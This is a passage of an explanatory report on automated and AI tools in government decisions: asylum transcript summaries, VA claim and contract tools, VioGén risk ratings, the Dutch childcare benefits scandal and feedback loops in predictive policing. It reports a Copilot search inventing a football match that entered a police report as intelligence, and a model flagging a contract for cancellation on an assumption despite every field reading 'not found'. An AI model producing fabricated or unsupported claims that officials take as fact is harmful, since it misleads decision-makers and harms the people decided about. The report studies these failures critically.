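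Those specialists removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled the cases as usual. Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions and found about the same quality with the tool as without it. This is reassuring about summaries an expert has already approved, but it doesn't show what an official would do with one of the faulty 9%, because officials never saw those. If the department stops checking every summary, the finding on quality will no longer apply.

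Officials in the pilot probably didn't decide from the summary alone. The summaries saved 23 minutes, or 32%, so reviewing a transcript took roughly 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Someone who spends 49 minutes on a transcript is likely still reading much of it. The Home Office also reports that no interviewee thought the summaries had influenced a decision. This is weaker evidence, because users said the summaries oriented them to the basis of a claim, and people can't easily tell how a first impression affected them.

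The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. Only 26 people answered the survey on the summary tool, and 42% of them thought the tool gave the right amount of information.

On 28 April 2025, the day before it published the evaluation, the Home Office announced that asylum caseworkers would use AI for both tasks. In the press release, quoted in EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, it promised savings of "up to an hour per case". The average savings from the two tools add up to an hour, but different offices tested them. The evaluation had recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring accuracy closely during it. According to the campaign group Open Rights Group, the policy search tool is now available to all asylum decision-makers.

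A Home Office minister told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim because it is only an aid. A legal opinion reported by EIN in March 2026 objects that both tools "create new text" for the official to consider, whereas an index would only organise the existing sources. Both descriptions are accurate, but calling the tool an aid isn't much of a safeguard, because an official can make every decision personally and still rely on an incomplete account. Applicants can't easily correct omissions in a summary they don't know exists, and SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that nobody tells them when the tools are used in their cases.

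The 9% figure is a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable than those of 2024. Only a new check of their summaries would show how often they still leave out something important.

### Evidence summaries for veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses automated summaries on a much larger scale. Its Automated Decision Support tool gathers evidence from a veteran's file and federal records into a summary sheet for the employee who rates the disability. By May 2026 it covered more than 170 diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military. VA describes the tool as machine learning, and it may not use a language model. But an employee who relies on the sheet has the same difficulty seeing what it leaves out.

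In 2023, VA's inspector general found that the tool missed relevant evidence and identified false evidence, which led to wrong decisions. VA made changes, and the inspector general accepted them in December 2025. Jason Anderson, a claims rater who left in May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to look for what it had missed.

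Members of Congress discussed such complaints at a House subcommittee hearing on 13 July 2026. Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that automation and AI pilots "often produce incorrect information" and that some examiners felt like unpaid software testers. The Republican chair, Tom Barrett, called for quality checks to ensure that a human always decides, as FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports.

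VA runs private medical records through automated review before employees see them. AFGE, the staff union, lists three resulting problems in its *Statement for the Record* (2026): mistakes about which conditions a veteran is claiming, information about conditions the veteran isn't claiming, and claims marked ready for a decision when they aren't. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, and it gives no error rate. Still, an employee who trusts a "ready" label may decide a claim before all the evidence is in.

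Language models may soon do more of this work. In *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), the chief scientist of Congress's audit office testified that VA is exploring them for document intake and preliminary decisions. He warned that their opacity could make errors hard for staff, and even for VA, to detect. However, VA has indefinitely paused a planned tool that would have proposed a disability rating for the employee to approve.

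VA does measure the accuracy of finished decisions. In Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), officials put accuracy at over 94% at the end of March, while a Democratic congressman pointed out that only 83.31% of whole claims were correct. These figures are compatible, because a claim counts as correct only if every medical issue in it is. If each issue independently has a 94% chance of being right, a claim with three issues has a chance of

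0.94³ ≈ 0.83.

Neither figure measures the tool's effect separately from other influences on accuracy. Officials called the 94% accuracy rate the best result in two years, so automation probably had not caused a large overall rise in errors by then. But VA had also added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and their growing experience could have hidden a smaller rise. VA also updates the tool every six to eight weeks, so a three-month accuracy rate combines decisions made with at least two versions.

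The complaints have continued. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, November 2026), VA employees say that an automated tool's mistakes can delay benefits or lead to denials.

### Contracts marked for cancellation

In 2025, a language model also labelled VA contracts for cancellation. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote the first version of the tool on his second day in the job. It marked contracts that VA could supposedly do without as "MUNCHABLE". The newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and published an investigation in June 2025.

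The tool first gave the model the opening 10,000 characters of a contract, about 2,500 words, and prompted it for details such as the total value. It then supplied the same text and prompted the model to classify the contract as munchable or not. The prompt included an instruction to spare work that directly supported patient care, but didn't explain what else a hospital needs to treat patients.

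The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct values were in a public database. It flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patient care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. ProPublica found that the model had filled in every field for that contract as "not found" and still flagged it, on the assumption that it covered administrative support.

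A better model would have fixed only some of this. Lavingia said he had to use an older one because VA already had a contract for it, and experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept over 50 times as much text. A newer model given the whole contract would probably have recognised the ceiling lifts. The vague instruction was a separate fault, similar to a wrong target in a scoring model. Lavingia's team revised the prompt after errors, but according to ProPublica, the clarifications dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag. Correcting only for missed contracts pushes a tool towards flagging more of them, whether or not the flags are right.

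Lavingia said that no contract was cancelled without human review, and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output. VA said its staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. This doesn't establish that the tool caused the cancellations. VA had cancelled nearly 600 of its 76,000 contracts, and if it had picked them at random, any group of 2,000 contracts would have included about 16 of them on average. The number of flagged contracts cancelled could be higher than two dozen, though, because VA had not published a full list.

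The quality of the review is also uncertain. Before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. Reviewers under such limits could hardly have made up for the pages the model never received.

### An invented football match

Everybody knew that the contracts tool's list came from software, but in Birmingham in October 2025, the people making a decision received a language model's output presented as police intelligence.

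Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on events at sports grounds, considered whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that West Midlands Police were the main influence on the decision to keep them out. On 10 October the police sent the group's chair a letter about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam a year earlier. Some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search. The group decided on the ban on 16 October. After public criticism, it asked for a written report so that it could reconsider the ban on 24 October.

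That report listed a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain, but no such match took place. A member of the force told Cooke, the head of the police inspectorate, that the claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant (*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, 2026).

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared a week later. The letter of 10 October matters more. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, but that the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they made their recommendation.

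People also made some of the mistakes. The report claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed. Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only when talking about a match in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of only one person who had been thrown into a canal, and that person was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the police's case. An officer who already expects a group of fans to be violent has little reason to check a search result that fits that expectation.

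The force had staff whose job was to validate intelligence, but not all of the report's material went through them. Looking up the fixture would have taken a minute. The force then struggled to trace the source of its statement. Its chief constable told MPs in December that the match hadn't come from an AI search, and on 6 January 2026 that the force didn't use AI. He corrected this six days later. The committee saw evidence that staff had used Copilot without authorisation and hadn't initially told him about it.

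A risk score is normally labelled as a score when it reaches an official. But once somebody pastes a language model's sentence into a report, nothing shows where it came from, so the next reader has no reason to treat it differently from an officer's own finding. In August 2026 the police watchdog announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

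Something similar may have happened at VA. At a hearing in April 2026, a congresswoman submitted a claim document. She said it cited Google on whether a veteran could work and then quoted text that appeared to be AI-generated. If she is right, checking the department's approved tools would not have caught this.

### When a text is better than a score

A language model can use information that most scoring models discard. Rotterdam's welfare model reduced some caseworkers' comments to a yes or a no, and the first version of Allegheny's tool ignored what the caller had just reported. A language model could use both and cite the sentence it relied on. An official who reads "detained twice, see answers 40 and 212" can check the claim in a minute, whereas a score of 14 gives them nothing to look up.

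A search tool that takes employees to the original document leaves less room for fabricated content than one that rewrites the document. The Home Office's policy search tool gave references with its answers, and officials had to open the full policy note before relying on an answer. For 82% of queries, users said the information and references were sufficient. VA's Smart Search, described in GovCIO Media's *VA Modernization Effort Dramatically Cuts Benefits Claims Backlog*, helps employees find relevant information in a veteran's evidence folder.

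Requiring references exposes inventions much better than omissions. A rule that every fixture needs a source would have caught the invented West Ham match. It would not reveal that the applicant's second arrest is missing from the summary, because a missing sentence has no reference to check. To find omissions, someone has to read at least some of the files in full and compare them with the summaries.

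Written reasons can also expose a fault. The ceiling-lift contract came with a row of fields marked "not found" and an explanation that was explicitly based on an assumption. A score of 17 out of 20 alone would have hidden both. Such explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer, so it is safer to treat them as claims to check than as records of its reasoning. But a few lines of ordinary code could have withheld the label from any contract with empty fields and sent the contract to a person to read.

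## How does a wrong recommendation spread to later decisions about the same person?

Officials record recommendations in files that other people use. Birmingham's safety group read about the invented football match in a police report that did not identify the source of the claim. A wrong score about a claimant or a family can pass between offices in the same way, even if the agency never retrains its tool on the resulting decisions.

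### How one flag leads to the next

In an invented example, a claimant's former partner moved out two years ago, but a population register still lists him at her address, so a benefit tool flags her for undeclared household income. The flag is wrong, and one phone call would resolve it.

The busy caseworker writes "possible fraud, under review" in the woman's file. The file doesn't include the score, threshold or address entry that led to the note. When the address register is corrected a year later, nobody reading the file can tell that the correction also removes the reason for the note.

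The city's housing office then looks at the same file. The benefit agency meant the fraud flag as a reason to check a claim. Even if only one flag in four is right, that may be good enough for deciding which claims to check, but it is a poor reason to refuse someone a flat. The housing office sees only the word "fraud" and cannot tell how often such flags are wrong.

Meanwhile the agency has suspended her payments, and she falls two months behind on rent. She will still owe this rent after the agency clears her, as people who received wrongful demands under Australia's Robodebt scheme also found. Another tool may use the arrears as an input and raise her risk score.

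One outdated address can lead to a fraud note, a housing refusal and unpaid rent, which can look like three separate warning signs to a later reviewer.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Agencies often rely on a second check to catch errors the first one missed. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and two reviewers each catch 60% of the errors that reach them. The first reviewer leaves 4% of cases wrong, and the second reduces that to 1.6%.

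This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, meaning that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second to catch than any other. If the second reviewer relies on the first one's file and catches only 10% of the remaining errors, 3.6% of cases stay wrong. With *e* for the share of cases the tool gets wrong, *c*₁ for the share of errors the first reviewer catches and *c*₂ for the share of the remaining errors that the second catches, the share still wrong at the end is

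*e*(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂).

Reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never see each other's work. If, for example, 60% of the errors are obvious from the documents and the other 40% depend on a fact that no document contains, each reviewer will catch the same 60%, so adding a second reviewer catches no more errors.

| Wrong cases per 1,000 | From the tool | After the first reviewer | After the second |
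|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 100 | 40 | 16 |
| Second relies on the first one's file | 100 | 40 | 36 |
| Both lack the same fact | 100 | 40 | 40 |

All three rows also depend on the assumption that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. In the middle row, it would help if the second reviewer reached a view before reading the first reviewer's conclusion. In the bottom row, someone has to get new information, for instance by talking to the affected person.

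### VioGén, from the police station to the court

Spain's VioGén system estimates how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. Police have used it since 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By September 2026, it covered 111,166 active and supervised cases (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*). After a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her, consults other sources and answers a questionnaire on topics such as weapons, threats and jealousy. The software adds up the answers using fixed weights and assigns a risk level. Women at the lowest levels mainly get follow-up calls, while those at the highest get round-the-clock protection.

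Police accept the risk level about 95% of the time, officials told The New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. The figure seems to be old, since *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, takes it from a study published in 2014. It also has a narrower meaning than most acceptance rates, because officers may raise the level but must accept one they think is too high.

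The police send the completed questionnaire and the risk level to the prosecutor and the judge. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband killed her. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk and protect her adequately.

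AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a case from Castellón in which a rating was used for a question it wasn't designed to answer. In 2018 a woman reported her husband's threats and asked a judge to stop him from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later the father killed both girls. The rating measured the danger to the mother, and VioGén only began to identify cases with children at risk the following year.

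Both judges also had other reasons, so neither case proves that a different rating would have changed the decision. A judge in Malaga told the BBC that VioGén is only one element she considers (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*). She sometimes grants an order to a woman with a low rating, and sometimes sees no danger where the rating is high. Juan José Medina, a criminologist who has studied the system, said nobody has systematically researched how it influences courts or police.

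Judges may also misread the levels. According to Eticas, the developers of an earlier version set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection. A "low" rating therefore partly reflects how many officers Spain has, which is reasonable for allocating patrols but has little to do with whether a woman needs a restraining order.

A low risk rating can matter even after a court has issued a restraining order. Lobna Hemid got a low rating in January 2022. She had been tired during the interview and wanted it to end, and her neighbours said the police hadn't questioned them. A few days later she won a restraining order, but family and friends said her husband largely ignored it. Her brother-in-law told The New York Times that when he asked her lawyer for help, he was told the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven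 weeks after the attack she had reported.

### How a low rating delays its own correction

Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the police protocol in force since mid-2025, acknowledges that the quality of the first assessment largely determines later assessments and protection. It also sets deadlines for routine reassessments according to the current risk level. Police must reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours, a high-risk case within seven days and a medium-risk case within 30. For a low-risk case, the limit is 60 days if a court has ordered protective measures and 90 if it hasn't. If the risk level is set too low, the next routine reassessment is therefore due later than it should be.

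A court's decision can reinforce the effect of a low risk rating. Police may close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force, so a judge who refuses an order because the rating is low also helps to meet a condition for ending police monitoring. As a safeguard, the protocol requires that before closing a case, officers have contacted the woman at least once, reassessed the risk after the court's decision and concluded that the conditions for another attack are absent. They must reopen the case if she files a new complaint against the same man. They must also tell the judge and the prosecutor if a reassessment raises the risk level, so a correction can reach the people who received the original rating.

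### What the homicide figures can show

The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them. Of these, 55 (56%) had been rated negligible or low risk. This percentage is not the tool's error rate, because the sample leaves out the far larger number of women, at every risk level, who survived.

When the newspaper published its report, 83% of active cases had one of the two lowest ratings. If the ratings had nothing to do with the risk of homicide, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have been in that group. The actual number was 55, which suggests that women with low ratings were in less danger than the others. This comparison is rough because the killings go back to 2010 and police change the ratings of active cases as they reassess them.

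An earlier sample of 15 cases is far too small to judge the tool by, though it looks worse. In 2014 a leaked judicial document showed that, of the 15 women killed that year after reporting their attacker, 14 had been rated as low or "non-specific" risk. By Eticas' figures, 94% of active cases were in the two lowest levels in 2015, so chance alone would produce about 14 out of 15.

Protection also distorts the figures. If police guards prevent the killing of some women with high ratings, those women don't appear in the sample, so the ratings look less accurate than they were.

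To measure the tool's errors, researchers need to know what happened to all the women at each risk level. Partial data released by the ministry show that about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk reported being harmed again. The true figures are probably higher, because some women don't report new attacks. A 2017 study by the ministry's own team put the tool's AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again than to one who isn't, and guessing would get 0.5. The tool is clearly better than guessing, but it will still give many women the wrong rating.

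### The ministry's defence and the revisions

The ministry told The New York Times that homicides are too rare to predict accurately. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment. The ministry added that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. These are fair objections to judging VioGén by homicides alone. But the ministry declined to disclose the ratings of all 247 women killed after an assessment, which would have allowed a better analysis.

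It also says it is an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence, and that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15%. The system may well deserve some of the credit, but Spain has no comparable group of women whom police protected without it, and policing and the willingness to report violence may also have changed since 2007. Eticas offered a free, confidential audit in 2018, but it never took place. A ministry official told the BBC that an external audit could endanger the women whose cases are on file.

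The ministry has revised the tool several times. In March 2019 it added a second calculation for the risk of a lethal attack, which can raise the risk level and alert the judge. The number of high-risk cases then almost doubled, according to the official in charge. The 2025 protocol removed the "negligible" level, partly because the name didn't fit the serious attacks that some women at that level later suffered. Removing the label should make it harder for a judge to think the lowest rating means there is no danger, but it doesn't by itself give anyone more protection.

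In October 2026, the Madrid region requested an urgent review of VioGén because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The share was about the same in 2021, and a small share doesn't in itself show that the ratings are wrong. In November, Spain's Transparency Council gave the Interior Ministry ten days to hand over its records of VioGén's technical incidents (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*).

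On 1 December the acting interior minister announced a new assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry prepared it after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, but that the next government will have to introduce it. Unless such an analysis also includes women who were not attacked again, it has the same weakness as the 98 homicide reports, because a factor common among homicide victims may be just as common among everyone else who goes to the police.

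### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, most of the harm came from what happened after someone fell under suspicion. Between 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The benefit covers between a third and 96% of childcare costs, depending on income, and parents must pay the rest.

Parents came under suspicion in more than one way, including through a risk model that the authority used from 2013 to score applications. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores without being told why they had scored high. For some of that time, the model included not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

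A separate anti-fraud team looked for suspicious childcare agencies and then investigated their clients. Its best-known case began with a tip about an agency in Eindhoven. Visits to 16 childminders produced no evidence of fraud, but in April 2014 the authority classed 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters. Almost all of them had dual nationality. In many such cases, the team assumed that 80% of the parents were guilty, without any figures to support this. An estimated 2,200 families suffered from these investigations, which led to 15 convictions and eight settlements. The small number of convictions doesn't support the 80% assumption, though it doesn't prove that everyone else was innocent.

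The next step was the repayment demand. The benefits law of 2005 had no hardship clause, and the authority interpreted it to mean that a parent who broke a rule had to repay everything. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,800, and the parent can prove paying only €1,000 of the remaining €1,200. The authority would demand the full €10,800 because of the missing €200. About 8,000 parents got into trouble over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unreported change in income.

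Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, also interpreted the law as requiring full repayment. It therefore had no reason to treat a demand for €10,800 over a €200 shortfall as an error.

### Debt relief, the list and family life

Dutch debtors could normally get a payment plan under which they paid what they could afford for two years, and the authority then stopped trying to collect the rest. A parent who owed €10,800 and could spare €100 a month would pay €2,400. But officials could label a parent's conduct "deliberate intent/gross negligence", which ruled out the standard plan. The same parent would then need nine years to pay off the full debt.

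An internal memo from 2016 recommended automatically giving this label to anyone with a childcare benefit debt above €3,000. The minister who released the memo in 2020 said it was unclear whether officials had followed it. If they did, the parent in the example would have received the label because of a €200 shortfall. The repayment rule turned that shortfall into a large debt, and officials would then have taken the size of the debt as a sign of bad intent.

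The tax authority also kept a list of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, called FSV. Staff, rather than the childcare risk model, produced the list by recording suspicions from many sources, including suspicions that nobody had properly investigated. The tax authority let staff in different departments consult the list and shared information from it with other public bodies. People on it could be refused a payment plan or debt relief, and most didn't know they were listed, so they couldn't ask for a correction. The Dutch data protection authority found that the list contained wrong and outdated entries and that the tax authority had kept data for too long. The tax authority shut the list down in February 2020 and was fined €3.7 million over it in 2022.

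Many families owed tens of thousands of euros and fell into severe hardship. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents who were placed outside the home between 2015 and 2020, which caused an outcry. It later compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made child-protection measures more likely, though such a comparison can't rule out that the debts broke up particular families. In December 2020 the government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each, and in January 2021 it resigned.

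### What the risk model did

Officials used the model to help choose whom to check, and it made some foreign parents more likely to be chosen. In 2020 the data protection authority called the benefits department's methods, which included the model and a wider use of nationality data, "unlawful, discriminatory and improper". But the model didn't set the size of the debts, deny anyone a payment plan or write the entries on the list.

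| Step | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Selecting applications for a check | Risk model |
| Treating an agency's clients as suspects | Anti-fraud team |
| Demanding full repayment for a small fault | The law, as the authority and the courts interpreted it |
| Refusing a payment plan | Officials' labels and internal rules |
| Keeping suspicions on file and sharing them | The suspected-fraud list |

If the authority had asked parents to repay only what they had been overpaid, most of those wrongly selected would have faced just some paperwork and worry. Choosing applications at random while keeping the full-repayment rule would have ended the model's discrimination, but a parent with a missing signature could still have lost the whole benefit.

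## How do a tool's errors enter the data it learns from next?

The Dutch suspicions spread because staff recorded them and other offices read them. Errors can also spread through the software itself when an agency trains the next version of a tool on cases that the current version helped to select. These errors can then reach people the agency has never dealt with.

### Outcomes that nobody records

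An error in a benefit claim stays hidden unless someone reviews the claim. The agency learns the true outcome, or label, only for cases on which it took a certain decision, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *Beyond Ads*. A tax office has to audit people to learn what they owe, and nobody records a restaurant's food safety violations unless an inspector visits.

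In the earlier worked example, 4,000 of 100,000 claims were wrong, and the tool flagged 3,200 of those and missed 800. If the agency reviews only flagged claims, its records will show 3,200 errors, a rate of 3.2% instead of 4%. The tool will also seem to have caught every error, because every recorded error comes from a claim it flagged. Developers who count unreviewed claims as correct will then train the next version on 800 wrong claims labelled as correct, and these are the kinds of claim the tool already misses. Training only on reviewed claims avoids the false labels, but those claims are not a fair sample of all claims. This was part of the problem in Rotterdam.

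Which mistakes stay hidden depends on the decision. Benefit reviews expose false positives but not false negatives. In detention decisions, the false positives stay hidden, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have absconded. If ICE releases someone who then absconds, the mistake becomes obvious. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about tools that predict reoffending, since the outcome is known only for prisoners who leave prison.

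An agency with limited staff therefore has to divide its checks between cases that look wrong and cases it could learn from. Henderson and colleagues warn that focusing too much on cases that look wrong means missing new problems, such as a new kind of tax shelter, while checking too many cases just to learn from them wastes resources. The usual remedy is to reserve some checks for a random audit sample.

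### Two districts with the same violation rate

Suppose a city has two equally large districts, and 5% of businesses in each break a safety rule. Last year, inspectors found 40 violations in 800 inspections in the first district and 10 in 200 inspections in the second. Next year's inspections depend on how the city's tool uses these results.

| How the tool divides next year's inspections | First district | Second district | Violations found |
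|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of violations found | 800 | 200 | 40 + 10 |
| All to the district with the most violations | 1,000 | 0 | 50 + 0 |
| By violations per inspection | 500 | 500 | 25 + 25 |

The tool that uses counts keeps the 80 to 20 split, because four times as many inspections find four times as many violations. This is a feedback loop, because the tool's recommendations shape the data that developers later use to train or judge it. The tool that sends every inspector to the top-ranked district makes the imbalance worse. The tool that uses rates calculates 5% for both districts, so an equal split is sensible.

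The city finds 50 violations whichever tool it uses, so officials can't tell from the total that anything is wrong. The burden falls on businesses in the first district, which face four times as many inspections as equally law-abiding businesses in the second. The city could also miss violations later. If the second district's rate rises to 8% and the city sends no inspectors there, it won't find out.

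Using rates only partly solves the problem. With only 200 inspections, chance alone could easily produce six or 14 violations instead of ten. The comparison also fails if inspectors choose businesses differently in each district, for instance by visiting the second district only after complaints.

### Simulated police patrols

Most research on these feedback loops concerns predictive policing, in which software recommends where officers should patrol. Ensign and colleagues analysed a model with one officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

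In the simplest version, the officer discovers crime at each area's true rate, residents report nothing, and patrols don't prevent crime. Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the mix of balls settles at a level that depends on the starting mix and chance in the draws. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second area, because its slightly higher number of discoveries per visit leads to more visits, which produce more discoveries.

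If a city only wants to catch as many offenders as possible, always patrolling the 11% area is the best choice. Ensign and colleagues instead assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would mean a split of about 52 to 48. Whichever goal the city has, always patrolling one area would make its records misleading, because nearly all recorded crime would come from that area.

Adding crimes that residents report weakens the loop in this model but doesn't eliminate it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the city would drop 90% of the discoveries there and 10% of those in the other area. This corrects for unequal patrols in much the same way as counting violations per inspection. In simulations with PredPol's published algorithm, a widely used American product, the correction brought predictions close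 to the assumed crime rates, though the predictions still fluctuated a lot. The correction might not work if reports and discoveries don't follow the true crime rates.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its daily predictions for 2011 with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. That gap came from the existing police records, before any feedback from the algorithm's predictions.

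To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them. When these extra crimes were added to its data, the algorithm predicted a growing gap in crime between the targeted areas and the rest of the city. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum answers the objections that people don't always use drugs at home and that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. She replies that the feedback loop would arise even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is true of the simulation, but the loop does depend on the 20% increase, which was assumed rather than measured.

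### What happened with real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports somewhat reassuring results from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map of 20 small target areas, drawn on some days by a human analyst and on others by an algorithm that Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests in the target areas were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

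The trial is weak evidence about feedback, though. The tool used burglaries and car crimes, which police mostly learn about from victims, so officers' own discoveries had little influence on the next map. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted about tools that use arrests or offences over which police have more discretion. The trial also didn't examine how years of use affect where police patrol.

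*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measured how patrols recommended by PredPol affected recorded crime in a large American jurisdiction. In November 2019 the police added burglaries to the crimes that the software used. The software kept calculating target areas the old way but no longer showed them to officers. Jabri compared areas of this kind that officers had been shown with similar ones that they never saw. Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30% lower in the areas officers were shown, with no sign that it had moved to neighboring areas. But calls about gunshots rose sharply, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call when police were nearby.

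Both effects changed the data the tool used. A drop in robberies lowers an area's predicted risk, so patrols move elsewhere, while extra gunshot calls raise the risk and bring patrols back. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes the tool counts. She also found that the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests for serious violence and in traffic incidents.

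The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed 5.9 million real PredPol predictions and found persistent racial and income differences between targeted and untargeted neighbourhoods. These differences could come from a feedback loop, biased records or real differences in reported crime, and the predictions alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

The software's effect also depends on what it replaces. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, produced similar feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some simulations, the feedback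 loop sent more officers to White neighbourhoods.

These studies show that patrols change recorded crime, as a feedback loop requires, but only the simulations show patrols becoming more concentrated over repeated updates. To test for this concentration in a real city, researchers would need to know what the tool recommended in each round, what officers did and how developers retrained the tool. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) calls for this kind of data on recommender systems generally.

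### Predictions that change the outcome

In policing and inspections, a recommendation affects which events the agency records, and it can also change the events themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it expects a default. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the bank's records will make its model look better than it is.

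Child-protection scores could have a similar effect. The tools in Allegheny County and Colorado predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and agencies rarely remove a child whose family they haven't investigated. If a high score leads to an investigation, it also raises the chance of the removal it predicted, even if the child is in no more danger than one with a lower score.

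A self-defeating prediction makes itself less likely to come true. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked. The fall in serious crime that Jabri reported is a milder case.

Retraining a model can be dangerous when its earlier predictions led people to prevent the harm it predicted. Suppose 20% of women in one group would be attacked again without police protection, and protection reduces this to 5%. A model trained on the resulting records would rate these women as safer than an unprotected group with a 10% risk. If police then moved the protection to the second group, the first group's risk would return to 20%. To avoid this, developers need to know who received protection and how much it reduced their risk.

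### Why a stable model can still be bad

Perdomo and colleagues put both kinds of prediction into one mathematical framework. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, *D*. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the model in use, so they write it as *D*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the model's settings. A model with settings *θ*ₛ is stable if

*θ*ₛ = arg min over *θ* of E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ).

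Here *z* is a case with its outcome, ℓ measures the model's error on that case, and E is the average. When the data come from using this model, no other model fits them better. Retraining a stable model therefore returns the same model. In the two-district example, the tool that uses counts is stable at 80 to 20. It would also be stable at 60 to 40 or any other split, because each split produces data with the same split.

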